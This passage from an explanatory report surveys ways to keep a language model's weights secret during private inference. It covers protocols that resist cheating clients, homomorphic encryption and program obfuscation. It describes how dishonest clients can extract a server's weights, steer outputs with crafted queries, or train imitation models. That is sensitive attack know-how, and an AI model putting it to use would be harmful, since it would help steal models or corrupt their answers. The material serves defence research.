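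*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that cheating clients could extract a server's whole model through the protocols of the time. Its defence attaches a check to each of the client's shares, and the client can continue only if the check succeeds. Once a question arrives, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as a similar protocol without the defence and exchanges 1.4 times as much data. Most of the extra work happens beforehand, in a preparation phase. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced the work in that phase.

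If BumbleBee slowed down by the same factor, LLaMA-7B would need 14 to 18 minutes per token, but both defences were designed for smaller networks and can't simply be added to a language model. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for BERT and GPT-2 that resists cheating and, after preparation, runs about as fast as BumbleBee. However, it needs three parties, so the owner and the client have to find a third that each trusts not to collude with the other.

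Most newer protocols still assume that clients are honest. *RobPI* (Xue, 2026) shows that a cheating client can manipulate a model's output using one-eighth to one-third as many queries as existing black-box attacks. The attack produces wrong answers rather than revealing weights, but it exploits the same assumption.

Purely homomorphic systems give a client fewer chances to cheat, because the client takes part only at the beginning and the end. It can still send input that isn't a real question. In the system by Fan and colleagues, for instance, the client could submit lists of numbers that correspond to no text, which would give it more control over the first layer than a user who has to type words. The client can also still use the answers to train an imitation of the model. *Gecko* (2026), a design that encrypts only the private part of a model, explicitly counts what a client learns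 from the answers as intended disclosure.

### A program the client can run but not read

Homomorphic encryption leaves the answer encrypted, so whoever has the key must decrypt it. *Program obfuscation* would remove this requirement. The owner would turn the model, including its weights, into a scrambled program that accepts an unencrypted question and returns an unencrypted answer. A client could run the program offline on any computer, without a TEE, but could not extract the weights.

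Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can scramble every program so that it still works but reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Cryptographers have since pursued a weaker goal called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version was made from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for years. But this guarantees only that the scrambled program reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would, so a model's weights may not stay hidden.

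The general constructions are still theoretical, and nobody has run one on anything close to a language model. They combine the kind of encryption described above with other components, so they would be slower than methods that are already thousands of times too slow for conversation.

Even a fast, perfectly scrambled program would solve only part of the owner's problem. A thief couldn't read the weights and would find it much harder to retrain the model or remove its safeguards. But a client could still copy the program file to another computer and run the model there. To tie the program to one machine, the owner would need either trusted hardware again or a program that must contact the owner before it answers.
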